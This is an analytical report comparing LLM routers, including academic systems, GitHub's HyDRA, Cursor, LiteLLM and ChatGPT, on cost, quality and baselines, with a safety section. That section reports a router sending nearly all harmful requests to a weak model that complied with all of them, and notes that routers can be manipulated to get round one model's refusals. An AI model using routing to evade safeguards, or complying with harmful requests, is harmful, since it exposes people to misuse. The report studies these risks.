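Switching models for only the final turn is a mild test. Ganz and colleagues had one model take over half-finished bug fixes from another, on all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They used two pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol, and switched at seven points, up to the median length of the first model's runs. The table shows averages for tasks still unfinished when the strong model took over. The costs include the weak model's work and all cache charges.

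| Strategy | Claude: fixed | Claude: cost | GPT: fixed | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Strong model continues the full conversation | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Strong model gets the weak model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
| Strong model gets only the edited files | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |
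| Strong model starts again from scratch | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |

When Opus continued Haiku's full conversation, it cost more than twice as much as Opus alone and fixed fewer bugs. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again, as Son and colleagues do in SWE-Router, was cheaper and better. Haiku takes about 80 steps on these tasks and Opus about 31, so the extra cost probably came from Opus reading Haiku's long conversation and rereading it on every turn.

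Both strong models did better when they saw less of the weak model's conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 79.7% of the bugs when it saw only the edited files and 67.5% when it saw everything.

At equal cost, none of the strategies that switched from a weak model to a strong one during a task beat randomly assigning each whole task to one of the two models. But these strategies switched at a set point, whether or not the weak model was failing. A system that escalates only the failing runs should do better, because it avoids paying for the strong model to take over work that was going well.

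Switching down to a cheaper model works better, at least for Claude. When Haiku continued a conversation that Opus had begun, it fixed 65.6% of the bugs at $0.51 each, while a random mix of the two models at that cost would have fixed about 59%. When Luna took over from Sol, it fixed 81.0% at $0.41 each, slightly fewer than the roughly 83% expected from a random mix. Only the Claude result beat a random mix, though Ganz and colleagues call both results favourable.

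A weak model benefits from seeing a strong model's conversation, which contains its reasoning about the problem. When Haiku got only Opus's edited files, without the conversation, it fixed 60.9% of the bugs instead of 65.6% and cost more. Luna's success rate also fell, from 81.0% to 75.4%. A strong model, however, seems to be misled by a weak model's reasoning.

### Switching less often

Routers can limit all of these losses by changing models only when a change is likely to help. Zhang and colleagues' router, MTRouter, chooses a model before every turn but usually keeps the same one. A small neural network uses the recent conversation to predict the task's final score for each of the six models, and the router picks the model with the highest predicted score. They trained the network on 29,693 runs, some with one model throughout and others with a random model on each turn. Collecting the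 runs cost about $1,620.

On ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, MTRouter scored 53.8 to GPT-5's 48.4 and cost 58.7% less. A random mix of GPT-5 and the cheap GPT-OSS-120B would have scored about 35 at MTRouter's cost. On Humanity's Last Exam, with web search and other tools, MTRouter got 26.0% right and GPT-5 got 25.1%, a difference within the margin of error, but MTRouter cost 43.4% less. A random mix at MTRouter's cost would have got about 18%.

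In its successful ScienceWorld runs, MTRouter switched models about five times. Router-R1, an earlier router that uses a language model to make each choice, switched about 20 times. The difference was largest after a mistake, such as an invalid command, when MTRouter kept the same model 90.2% of the time and Router-R1 38.3%. MTRouter's next turn was also more likely to be free of errors, which suggests that one failed command is poor evidence that a model can't do the job.

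The savings are probably overstated, though. Kumar points out that Zhang and colleagues calculate costs from a flat price table. They discuss the loss of the cache but don't include it in the costs. Flat prices inflate the cost of the GPT-5 baseline, which would have had a warm cache throughout. The runs were also fairly short, with at most 50 turns on ScienceWorld and 30 on the exam questions.

The simplest policy is to choose a model at the start of a task and never switch. *TRACE-Router* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) does this. It tries different models on incoming tasks, records how each task turns out, and gradually favours the models that do well. Sending every call in a task to the same model keeps the cache. It also makes learning easier, because the router doesn't have to work out which of many choices caused a failure.

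On Terminal-Bench, a test of long command-line tasks, TRACE-Router scored 7.1 points higher than the best single model and took 36% less time. On tau2-Bench, another agent test, it beat a mix of single models with the same delay by 7 to 8 points. Raj and colleagues optimise for accuracy and speed and report no costs in dollars, so they don't show how much money keeping the cache saves.

A router that chooses a model only once, at the start of a task, may have little information about what comes later. In Agarwal and colleagues' replay, their router lost 5.7 points of accuracy when it couldn't revise its first choice. On ScienceWorld, the best of the routers that chose only at the start scored 36.8, well below both MTRouter and GPT-5. But those routers were built for single questions, whereas TRACE-Router learns from finished tasks.

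A compromise is to allow a switch only when a new cache has to be built anyway. This happens at the start of a session, after a long pause, and after *compaction*, when the agent software replaces a long conversation with a summary. Some commercial routers already choose a model at these points.

In the worked example, suppose the strong model compacts the 100,000 tokens into a 5,000-token summary. Reading the cached conversation and writing the summary costs 17.5 cents. The next model then has to process the summary as new text, which costs about 3 cents on the strong model and 0.6 cents on the weak one. After that compaction, the weak model is cheaper from its first turn. Compacting a conversation just to switch models wouldn't be worth it for a short job, because the summary costs more than the weak model's first reading of the full conversation.

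Ganz and colleagues' results support switching at this point. When Opus received a summary of Haiku's work instead of the full conversation, the average cost fell from $1.61 to $0.75 and Opus fixed slightly more bugs. For the GPT models, the cost fell from $0.36 to $0.27. A summary therefore removes much of the cost of the handover, but Opus still fixed fewer bugs than it did working alone, so some of the weak model's mistakes carry over.

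Anthropic advises Claude Code users to pick a model and effort level at the start of a session and to compact at natural breaks between tasks. LiteLLM's setting for keeping a conversation on one model is off by default, but LiteLLM recommends it for long Claude Code sessions where changing models would alter behaviour the user depends on. Waiting for a break also has a drawback, since a weak model that gets stuck just after a break may take many turns before the router can replace it.

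## What commercial routers report

GitHub Copilot is one of the products that switch models only at such breaks. Several makers of commercial routers, including Copilot's, have published results that look much better than the independent ones. The companies report savings of between a quarter and two-thirds with little or no loss of quality. Wang and colleagues, however, found no commercial setting that beat a random mix of two good models, and OpenRouter's automatic setting did badly in *LLMRouterBench*. Much of the difference comes from what each company compares its router with.

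### How Copilot's Auto setting works

According to GitHub's *Getting more from each token*, the Auto setting in its coding assistant, Copilot, combines information from two systems. One tracks which models are available, fast and free of errors at that moment. The other, a router called HyDRA, estimates what the task needs.

Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues (2026), in *HyDRA*, describe how the Microsoft team built it. Most routers predict which model will succeed. HyDRA predicts how much a request demands of four abilities: reasoning, writing code, debugging and using tools. A small encoder reads the user's latest message, up to 512 tokens, and gives each ability a score from 0 to 1. A settings file rates every model on the same four abilities, using public benchmark results. For each model, the router then calculates

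- shortfall = the sum, over the four abilities, of weight × (demand − the model's rating), counting only abilities where demand is higher

and picks the cheapest model whose shortfall is within a threshold. Suppose a request scores 0.6 for debugging, 0.4 for reasoning and nothing for the other two, and a cheap model is rated 0.5 on everything. If every weight is 1, the shortfall is 0.1, because spare reasoning ability can't make up for weak debugging. With a threshold of 0.24 the cheap model gets the request, and with a threshold of 0.05 a stronger one does.

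This design avoids Switchcraft's problem with new models. GitHub adds a model by editing the settings file. Over four months, GitHub added six models and removed three without retraining the router.

To train HyDRA, the team had a cheap model and a strong one answer about 50,000 real Copilot requests, and a third model scored both answers from 1 to 5 on each ability. The demand for each ability is the strong model's lead on it divided by five. If the strong model scores 5 on debugging and the cheap one scores 3, the demand for debugging is 0.4. If they tie, it is zero. Demand therefore measures how much the strong model helps, which is more useful to a router than how hard the request is.

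The labels are only as reliable as the judge, though. When human reviewers scored 3,819 tasks, a model acting as judge agreed with them only weakly (0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). HyDRA did better, at 0.40, but its agreement with the reviewers on tool use was about zero, and tool use carries the largest weight in the shortfall.

### HyDRA on 500 software bugs

Garg and colleagues tested HyDRA on all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, letting it choose among five models. They measured savings against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive of the five. The last column shows what a random mix of the single models in the table would score at the same cost.

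| Strategy | Bugs fixed | Cost, as a share of Sonnet's | Random mix at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 for everything | 74.2% | 100% | |
| HyDRA, highest quality | 75.4% | 87.1% | 74.0% |
| HyDRA, conservative | 74.0% | 45.9% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex for everything | 73.4% | 42.7% | |
| HyDRA, aggressive | 71.0% | 27.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini for everything | 69.4% | 21.4% | |

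HyDRA's headline result is for its conservative setting, which fixed one bug fewer than Sonnet and cost 54.1% less. But GPT-5.3 Codex alone fixed only three bugs fewer than HyDRA and cost even less, so a team already using Codex would have paid about 7% more to switch to the router.

HyDRA fixed two to seven more of the 500 bugs than the random mix at each of the three settings. The margin of error on each success rate is about four percentage points, or 20 bugs, so this is weak evidence that HyDRA routes better than chance. Its thresholds also come from a sweep over the same 500 bugs, which favours the router, although the mix also benefits from hindsight.

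HyDRA did less well on two other coding benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, its conservative setting solved fewer problems than Codex alone and cost almost twice as much. On BigCodeBench, its aggressive setting solved only slightly more problems than GPT-5.4 mini and cost nearly four times as much.

The most relevant test used 8,040 real Copilot requests in 16 languages, with a model judging the answers. Garg and colleagues score each strategy by its successes as a percentage of an oracle's. Codex scored 83.4 and GPT-5.4 mini 77.4. The HyDRA router scored 80.6 at its more careful setting, while a random mix of Codex and GPT-5.4 mini at the same cost would have scored 80.7. At the cheaper setting, HyDRA scored 79.1, against 78.8 for the mix. So on Copilot's own traffic, HyDRA did about as well as random selection at the same cost. It did beat GitHub's previous router, which scored about a point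 less than a random mix would have.

### HyDRA against OpenRouter and Azure

Garg and colleagues also compared HyDRA with other routers on SWE-bench Verified. Every router chose from the same three models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2), which removes the main problem with comparing commercial products. Azure's model router, also called the Foundry router, is another Microsoft product. Savings are relative to GPT-5.2, and the random mix combines GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini.

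| Router | Bugs fixed | Saving | Random mix at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 for everything | 73.2% | | |
| Avengers-Pro, conservative | 72.0% | 15.6% | 70.5% |
| HyDRA, conservative | 70.8% | 16.2% | 70.4% |
| OpenRouter auto, quality | 70.8% | 4.9% | 72.3% |
| HyDRA, aggressive | 66.0% | 44.1% | 65.5% |
| Azure, quality | 65.0% | 36.3% | 66.8% |
| OpenRouter auto, cost | 64.4% | 44.2% | 65.4% |
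| Avengers-Pro, aggressive | 64.0% | 46.7% | 65.0% |
| Azure, balanced | 59.6% | 66.2% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 mini for everything | 57.4% | 90.1% | |

GitHub accurately advertises that HyDRA matches OpenRouter with 3.3 times the savings. HyDRA saves 16.2% and OpenRouter 4.9%, so a customer would pay only about 12% less with HyDRA. Both fixed significantly fewer bugs than GPT-5.2 alone.

OpenRouter and Azure scored one to two points below the random mix at both of their settings, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' independent finding that they do worse than chance. HyDRA scored half a point above the mix. Avengers-Pro, the academic router that did well in *LLMRouterBench*, had the largest lead at its conservative setting but scored below the mix at its aggressive one. It also had some help because the team had tuned it on other coding benchmarks. Microsoft tested its own router but published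 enough detail for outsiders to see that the lead is small.

### HyDRA in live use

GitHub then ran a 14-day live A/B test with nearly a million Copilot users in each group. One group got HyDRA and the other got GitHub's previous automatic setting. Such a test is more convincing than a benchmark because it covers real requests and includes the cost of caching and failed attempts.

With HyDRA, the median time to complete a response fell by 6.4%, errors per turn fell by 17.7% and the cost per request fell by 2.3%. Total cost stayed about the same because users sent more requests. The number of users who came back on later days didn't change. Garg and colleagues investigated a few slightly worse results and attributed them to the agent software or to users trying out models.

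They also estimate that HyDRA costs Microsoft 7% to 20% less than sending all of this traffic to the flagship model. They had to calculate this saving because no group in the test used the flagship for everything. The estimate is far below the 54.1% from SWE-bench, but it is probably the better guide to what a large deployment saves.

Customers don't necessarily receive those savings. When GitHub released task-based routing in May 2026, it charged users the price of whichever model Auto chose, minus 10%, according to GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code*. At that time, Auto could choose only from models in the lower part of GitHub's price scale. GitHub has since said that its free and student plans will offer only Auto.

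### Cursor Router

Cursor, a rival coding tool, launched its router for business customers on July 22, 2026. It trained the router on more than 600,000 live requests and evaluated it in live tests on millions more. Cursor researchers O'Keefe and Volkov explain the design in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*.

The router first uses a model called Compass to predict whether the user will be satisfied with the response to this turn. If that seems likely enough, it sends the turn to Grok, which is cheap. Otherwise it classifies the turn by area (such as front end or databases), by task (such as fixing bugs or writing tests) and by features such as whether it involves visual changes. It then picks the model with the best record on that kind of work, while keeping to an average budget per turn. In Cursor's data, GPT-5.6 Sol did well at planning, Opus at jobs such as database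 queries, and Fable at debugging and visual work.

The second stage resembles the table of best models per task type that worked for Lee, but with far more data and finer categories. A frontier model becomes eligible for a category when Cursor is about 75% confident that it beats the cheap model there. This threshold is low, since a model with no advantage would meet it about one time in four. With several models and many categories, some of the table's entries are probably due to chance. Cursor tests the finished policy on held-out data and then on live traffic, which should catch a policy that fails overall.

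Users were satisfied with 96% of the turns that Compass rated most likely to succeed and 71% of those it rated least likely. But a low rating doesn't show that a stronger model would have done better, since some requests get unsatisfying answers from any model.

To measure quality, Cursor infers satisfaction from the user's next message, treating a new task as a good sign and a correction as a bad one. It also tracks the *keep rate*, the share of the agent's code that stays in the codebase over time. Its reported results mostly cover satisfaction and cost. In July, its higher-quality mode, Auto Intelligence, came close to Fable's satisfaction at about 60% lower cost, and the cheaper Auto Balance beat Opus 4.8 at about 36% lower cost.

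The results differ slightly when cost is measured per commit (a saved set of code changes). A commit cost $12.69 with Fable 5, $7.34 with Opus 4.8, $6.76 with Auto Intelligence and $4.63 with Auto Balance. By this measure, Auto Intelligence was 47% cheaper than Fable 5, not 60%, and only 8% cheaper than Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol cost the same per commit as Auto Intelligence, though Cursor says its users were less satisfied.

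Cursor also reports that three large customers paid 30% to 50% less during two weeks of early access than the same traffic would have cost at Opus 4.8's prices. Dozens of companies took part, so these three may not be typical, and the comparison doesn't show what they were spending before.

By the August update, Auto Intelligence had passed Fable on satisfaction at 68% lower cost, and Auto Balance was 41% cheaper than Opus 4.8. Cursor had added Opus 5 to the pool by then but still measured savings against Opus 4.8, so the router's improvement includes the benefit of a newer model that customers could have used directly.

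SpaceX, which makes Grok, has since bought Cursor and renamed it Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX now both runs the router and sells the model that receives the easy turns. Nothing suggests this has changed the routing, but customers have a reason to check.

### Cloudflare and Replit

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that carries website traffic, announced its router on September 30. The router weighs the expected quality of an answer against its token cost, according to Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026). InfoQ reports that in Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and had a success rate ten points lower.

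Whether that is good depends on how the cheap models in the pool did by themselves. Suppose one of them costs a fortieth as much as Opus 5.5, as Haiku 5.5's tokens do. Splitting requests randomly between that model and Opus, at a third of Opus's cost, would send about 68% of them to the cheap model. This mix would lose ten points if the cheap model alone were about 15 points worse than Opus. If the gap were smaller, the random mix would do better than the router at the same cost.

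Unlike Cloudflare, which acknowledges a loss of quality, Replit claims "the same output quality at 65% lower cost" than an earlier version of its own Max Mode (*Intelligent Model Routing*, 2026). Replit, which makes a tool for building apps, gives no sample size or method, so the figure is weak evidence.

### How little 21 tasks can show

LiteLLM tested its router on 21 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. A classifier sorted each turn into one of four levels of complexity. The simplest turns went to Claude Haiku 4.5, the next level to Sonnet 5 and the top two to Opus 5. LiteLLM tried five versions of the classifier and compared them with using each model alone.

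| Setup | Solved, of 21 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 for everything | 16 | $19.74 |
| Router, GPT-5.4 mini classifier | 16 | $14.34 |
| Router, GPT-4o mini, last three user messages | 16 | $18.58 |
| Router, GPT-4o mini, latest message only | 14 | $12.86 |
| Router, fixed rules | 14 | $11.11 |
| Router, GPT-4o mini, last six messages with replies | 13 | $17.23 |
| Sonnet 5 for everything | 12 | $9.76 |
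| Haiku 4.5 for everything | 7 | $4.24 |

The best router solved as many tasks as Opus 5 for 27% less, based on actual spending, including the classifier and all cache losses. It saved money even though it often switched models and read 78% of its input from the cache, compared with 89% for Opus alone.

The tie in quality is much weaker evidence. With 16 successes in 21 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 89%. If tasks are independent, a router with a true success rate ten percentage points below Opus 5's would still match or beat it in roughly three out of ten tests of this size. The router LiteLLM highlights is also the best of five, so some of its score is probably luck.

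LiteLLM's other results show how much such small tests vary. Its *Public Benchmarks* describes a later test on the same 21 tasks, in which version 1 of its rule-based classifier solved 11 for $14.06. In the table above, what appears to be the same classifier solved 14 for $11.11. That three-task difference is larger than the router's lead over a random mix of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, which would solve about 14 tasks for $14.34.

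On larger samples, the router saved more but did not match the frontier model's quality. Across 220 questions from six public benchmarks, it passed 91.8%, compared with 94.5% for the frontier model, and cost 40.4% less than Opus 5. On RouterArena's 8,399 prompts, it cost 74.5% less and kept 87.3% of the frontier model's quality.

LiteLLM also reports that its router "matched or beat" the current model on 88.1% of 143 responses from its own live traffic, judged blind by another model. The router won 9.8% of the comparisons, lost 11.9% and tied the rest, so the current model matched or beat the router in 90.2% of them.

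### A live deployment, priced after the fact

LiteLLM's largest reported saving comes from one customer. In *51% Cost Savings Reported From a Live Production Deployment*, Lo describes a company with more than 450 users that spent $11,736 on 272,876 requests sent through the router between April 15 and August 9, 2026. Lo calculates that sending every request to the top model would have cost $23,985.

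Lo estimated the top model's cost without running it on this traffic, by multiplying the tokens each request actually used by the top model's prices. Lo calls the result a conservative floor, arguing that top models usually write more because they reason more, but that isn't reliably true. Gemini 3 Flash used more thinking tokens than Google's flagship in LiteLLM's own benchmark, and weak agents often take more turns than strong ones to finish the same job.

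The calculation also assumes that the top model would have had the same cache hits and misses as the router, including the misses caused by switching models. A conversation that stayed on the top model would have avoided those misses, so the calculation overstates both the baseline cost and the savings, by an amount that can't be worked out from the published totals.

Lo also says that 95% of the requests never needed the top model. The records show only that the router didn't send them there. Without any measure of quality, nobody can tell how many of those answers were good enough. Savings rose from 42.9% in the first full month to 60.7% in August as the customer adjusted which model handled each level of complexity. The records also don't show whether the customer was learning which requests were easy or just sending harder ones to cheaper models.

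### The router in ChatGPT

The router that reached the most people launched with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, and OpenAI did not market it as a way to save money. The system had two main models, a fast one for most questions and a slower reasoning model for hard ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) says that the router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained the router on signals that included when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

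The router was meant to spare people a confusing list of models and to give reasoning to those who had never chosen it. It seems to have worked. A few days after the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

But the launch went badly. Altman said that the router was down for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", and that OpenAI was changing how the router chose between the two models. OpenAI had also removed older models from the menu, which upset many users who liked GPT-4o's conversational style. Within a week, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users and let people choose between automatic routing, the fast model and the reasoning model.

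In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had withdrawn automatic switching from its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. Those users got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select reasoning themselves. Reasoning answers take longer, and WIRED reported that the router had hurt ChatGPT's daily usage. OpenAI also had a financial reason for the change, since it pays for the extra computation when a free user gets a reasoning model.

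This history shows the risk of judging routers by accuracy and cost alone. Sending more questions to a better model probably improved the answers, but many people apparently preferred a quick reply or a model whose style they were used to. No benchmark described so far would have measured either preference.

### What the savings are counted against

A router's savings depend on what it is compared with. In the running example, a router that sends half the tasks to each model costs $0.30 per task, 40% less than using the strong model for everything. A customer whose developers had already been splitting their work evenly by hand would save nothing, and one who had been using only the weak model would pay three times as much.

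The published claims are just as sensitive to the baseline:

| Router | Saving as claimed | Against another baseline |
|---|---|---|
| HyDRA on SWE-bench | 54.1% less than Sonnet 4.6 | about 7% more than GPT-5.3 Codex |
| HyDRA in live use | 7–20% less than the flagship for everything | about the same as the previous router |
| Cursor's Auto Intelligence, July | about 60% less than Fable | 8% less than Opus 4.8, per commit |
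| TrueFoundry's Auto Routing | 69% less than Opus 5 | about 50% less than an older top model |

The last row comes from TrueFoundry, a gateway company that publishes both figures on the same page. If most companies do use the most powerful model for everything, as Not Diamond's chief executive says, comparing a router with that model is fair. But Cursor reports that about 60% of its users rely on one model as their "daily driver" and the other 40% already use several, so practice there seems more mixed. Cursor doesn't say whether the 60% always choose a top model.

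The baseline should also run under realistic conditions. In its caching tests, LiteLLM uses a frontier model with caching on as the baseline, because a model billed at full price for every token would be too easy to beat. By that standard, the estimate for LiteLLM's 450-user customer is too generous.

Baselines also go out of date within months. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that Opus 5.5 was released on September 22 with prices 20% below Opus 5's. Anthropic says that typical workloads cost about 40% less because the new model also uses fewer tokens. A customer using Opus 5 for everything could therefore save about as much by changing one model name as Cursor's Auto Balance saved against Opus 4.8. A router can use the cheaper model too, so its costs should fall, but the savings percentages from July and August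 no longer describe what a new customer would save.

### What live tests add, and what satisfaction misses

Live tests are still the best evidence in favour of commercial routers. They include cache losses, repeated requests and the ordinary mix of easy and hard work, which most offline benchmarks leave out. They also reveal effects that offline tests would miss. HyDRA, for example, lowered the cost per request but not the total bill, because people sent more requests. Cursor's claim that its router beats Opus 4.8 for less money comes from a live test, so it deserves more weight than a result from replaying old questions, even though Cursor ran the test itself and hasn't published margins of error or the sample size for each group.

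User satisfaction is harder to trust. Someone who doesn't notice a mistake will move on to the next task, which Cursor records as a success. In Eisele's example of the service that creates duplicate orders after a timeout, a fix that handles only the obvious case would probably pass, and the fault might not show up for weeks. The keep rate has a similar weakness because code with a hidden fault stays in the codebase until somebody finds the fault. The risk is greatest for a router, since Cursor trains its router to maximise the same signal it uses to judge the router's performance. If cheap models make mistakes that are harder to notice, training will steer the router towards them.

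The same behaviour can also mean opposite things. In GitHub's test, people with HyDRA sent 1.7% more messages, which Garg and colleagues count as better engagement. Cursor would count some of those messages as corrections, and so as signs of failure. Reading a sample of the messages would show which interpretation is right.

A customer can avoid most of these problems by running a test on its own requests. Microsoft's *How to run evals for the model router* (2026) offers free software for comparing Azure's router with any single model. The software has a model judge each pair of answers in both orders, and it includes the router's fee, which Microsoft charges on input tokens on top of the chosen model's price. This fee can be a large part of the bill when the router picks a very cheap model. A careful customer would compare the router with several single models, including a cheap recent one,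 and have a person check some of the answers that the judge accepted.

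## Safety, high-stakes requests and knowing which model answered

Accuracy and satisfaction scores usually count every request equally, even though one wrong answer may waste a few seconds and another may injure someone. The requests where a mistake could cause harm aren't necessarily the difficult ones.

### Easy questions with serious consequences

Suppose a pharmacy's AI assistant handles 1,000 requests a day, and 20 of them ask it to convert a child's dose from milligrams to millilitres. The calculation is easy, so assume the weak model gets it right 98% of the time and the strong model 99.5%. A misplaced decimal point could give the child ten times the intended dose.

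If a router is set to value every correct answer at $4, the strong model's extra 1.5 percentage points of accuracy are worth 6 cents per question. The strong model costs 40 cents more per question, so the router picks the weak one. Over a year this saves $2,920 and produces about 110 more wrong doses.

The router predicted both models' success rates perfectly, but it valued a correct answer at only $4. If a wrong dose does $1,000 of harm, the strong model's advantage is worth $15 per question, far more than the extra 40 cents it costs.

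Tuning the router for average accuracy makes the problem worse. Sending the dose questions to the weak model lowers overall accuracy by only 0.03 points. The $8 a day it saves would pay for the strong model on 20 ordinary requests, where it succeeds 20 points more often, and so get four more of them right. A router with an accuracy target should therefore neglect the doses. (The strong model would still get about 37 doses wrong a year, so a pharmacist should check the result whichever model answers.)

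### What routers do with harmful requests

An overall score also hides how a router treats each kind of request. Kassem and colleagues built the DSC benchmark (for "diverse, simple and categorized") to examine this. Its nine prompt sets cover coding, maths, translation, factual questions, everyday instructions, privacy and safety. They include 540 easy programming problems, 1,000 arithmetic word problems, 200 messages containing personal information and 50 harmful requests.

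The researchers tested three RouteLLM routers, which chose between GPT-4o and a small open-weight model, and two routers that Amazon sells through its Bedrock service. The table gives the share of each set that each router sent to the stronger of its two models.

| Router | Basic coding | One-step sums | Writing | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 100% | 100% | 20% | 4% |
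| RouteLLM, BERT | 100% | 98% | 45% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, Llama | 92% | 100% | 55% | 48% |
| Amazon, Meta models | 32% | 70% | 75% | 69% |
| Amazon, Anthropic models | 30% | 64% | 70% | 10% |
| Random choice | 57% | 50% | 55% | 50% |

The RouteLLM routers tend to treat maths and code as hard subjects, which mostly wastes money. Their handling of harmful requests is more worrying. The matrix factorisation router sent 48 of the 50 harmful requests to the weak model, Mistral-7B, which complied with every harmful request in the test. GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones. A company that had chosen GPT-4o partly for its refusals would have lost nearly all of them by adding this router.

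The researchers found very similar prompts in the router's training data for 45 of those 48 requests, so the router probably learned this behavior from that data. People voting on pairs of answers may tend to mark down refusals, which would teach the router that the strong model does badly on such prompts.

The messages containing personal information went to the two models in roughly equal numbers, and Kassem and colleagues saw no cause for concern. An even split could still be a problem for a hospital that is allowed to share patient records with only one of the providers.

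The safety test is small and uses old models. Kassem and colleagues report compliance only for GPT-4o and Mistral, so the 10% for Amazon's Anthropic router may be harmless if its cheaper model also refuses. People can also manipulate routers, so a company shouldn't rely on a safeguard that only one model in its pool has.

### Stakes that appeared forty turns ago

InfoQ reported that practitioners doubt that Cloudflare's router can still judge the stakes of a request late in a long agent session. Cloudflare's published success rate and cost can't resolve this doubt, because neither reflects how serious each failure is.

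Other routers besides Cloudflare's have this problem. LiteLLM gives the example of a user who asks for a plan to redesign a component and then replies "Yes, go ahead". Its classifier used to read only the current turn, so it could rate the reply as simple even though the reply authorised substantial work. The version that uses a language model can now read earlier turns, but the rule-based version can't. TrueFoundry's router reads only the last user message and the last system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. If the developer writes there that the agent works on live payments, the classifier reads that on every turn, but it would miss a warning the user gave in an earlier message.

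Letting the classifier read more of the conversation may not fix this. In LiteLLM's 21-task test, the version that read the most did worst, though with so few tasks this may be chance. The agent software could instead keep track of the stakes. For example, once a session has touched a live database, the software could keep it on the strong model until the end, whatever the later messages look like.

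### Switching models for safety

Sending a dangerous request to a weaker model is sometimes the right decision. Anthropic does this because its most capable model could give a malicious user too much help. Its top models, Fable and Mythos, share the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards that allow Anthropic to offer it to everyone.

When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 answered the requests that these safeguards caught. Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. The fallback model now depends on the subject of the request, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

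| Model the user chose | Risky biology | Offensive cybersecurity | Some frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | no switch | Opus 4.8 | no switch |

Small AI classifiers check every request, including files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a switch. In Claude's own applications, the Opus model then answers in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model.

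This design accepts many false alarms because missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic. Anthropic acknowledges this tradeoff in biology, where the false alarms affect legitimate researchers. On average, under 5% of sessions are flagged, but the rate can be much higher for a virologist, and Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August, which suggests that most of the original blocks had been unnecessary.

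Anthropic also covers most of the cost of losing the prompt cache by charging for the old text at the cached-read price (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*).

### Who can see which model answered

Anthropic tells users when it switches models for safety. Products that switch to save money differ on this.

In GitHub Copilot, users can hover over a response to see which model wrote it. According to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users*, they can also switch between Auto and a named model for each response, and Auto stays within the limits administrators set.

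By default, Cursor doesn't show which model its router chose. Cursor recommends this setting in its router documentation and explains in *Available models* that it is "so you judge results on merit". A team's administrators can display the model instead. They can also lock everyone to Auto, though this lock is off by default. If they lock Auto and leave the model hidden, developers can neither choose the model nor see which one they got.

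Cursor's argument for hiding the model's name is reasonable, since people do favour models for their names or their novelty. Hiding the name removes that bias and probably also gives Cursor cleaner data, since it trains the router on users' reactions. But a developer who doesn't know which model answered can't learn that it handles a particular codebase badly, or notice that a hard task went to a cheap model. Cursor could get most of the benefit by hiding the name during the work and showing it afterwards in a log.

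According to the documentation, the router won't run if a company blocks the required Grok model. At launch in July, Cursor required Grok 4.5 as the "price-efficient" option, and it now requires Grok 4.6. Blocking either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5 only makes routing worse, but blocking both also disables the router.

### What the owner gains

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that SpaceX, which makes Grok, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14. The Grok requirement came three weeks earlier, so the completed purchase can't explain it, though the deal may already have been planned.

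The requirement now benefits the owner whichever model the router picks. In the two modes that bill by model, Cursor charges that model's published price. When the model is another company's, most of the money goes to that company, and Cursor usually adds a fee. When it is Grok, SpaceX keeps all the money.

A router needs a cheap, capable model in its pool, but that model doesn't have to be Grok, and Grok isn't always the cheapest choice. Grok 4.5 and 4.7 both cost $2 per million input tokens, $6 for output and $0.50 for cached reads, and Grok 4.6 presumably costs about the same. In a conversation of 5,000 cached tokens, a 2,000-token reply costs about 1.5 cents on Grok and 4.1 cents on Opus 5.5. In a conversation of 100,000 cached tokens, a 500-token reply costs about 5.3 cents on Grok and 3 cents on Opus 5.5, because rereading the conversation costs two and a half times as much on Grok.

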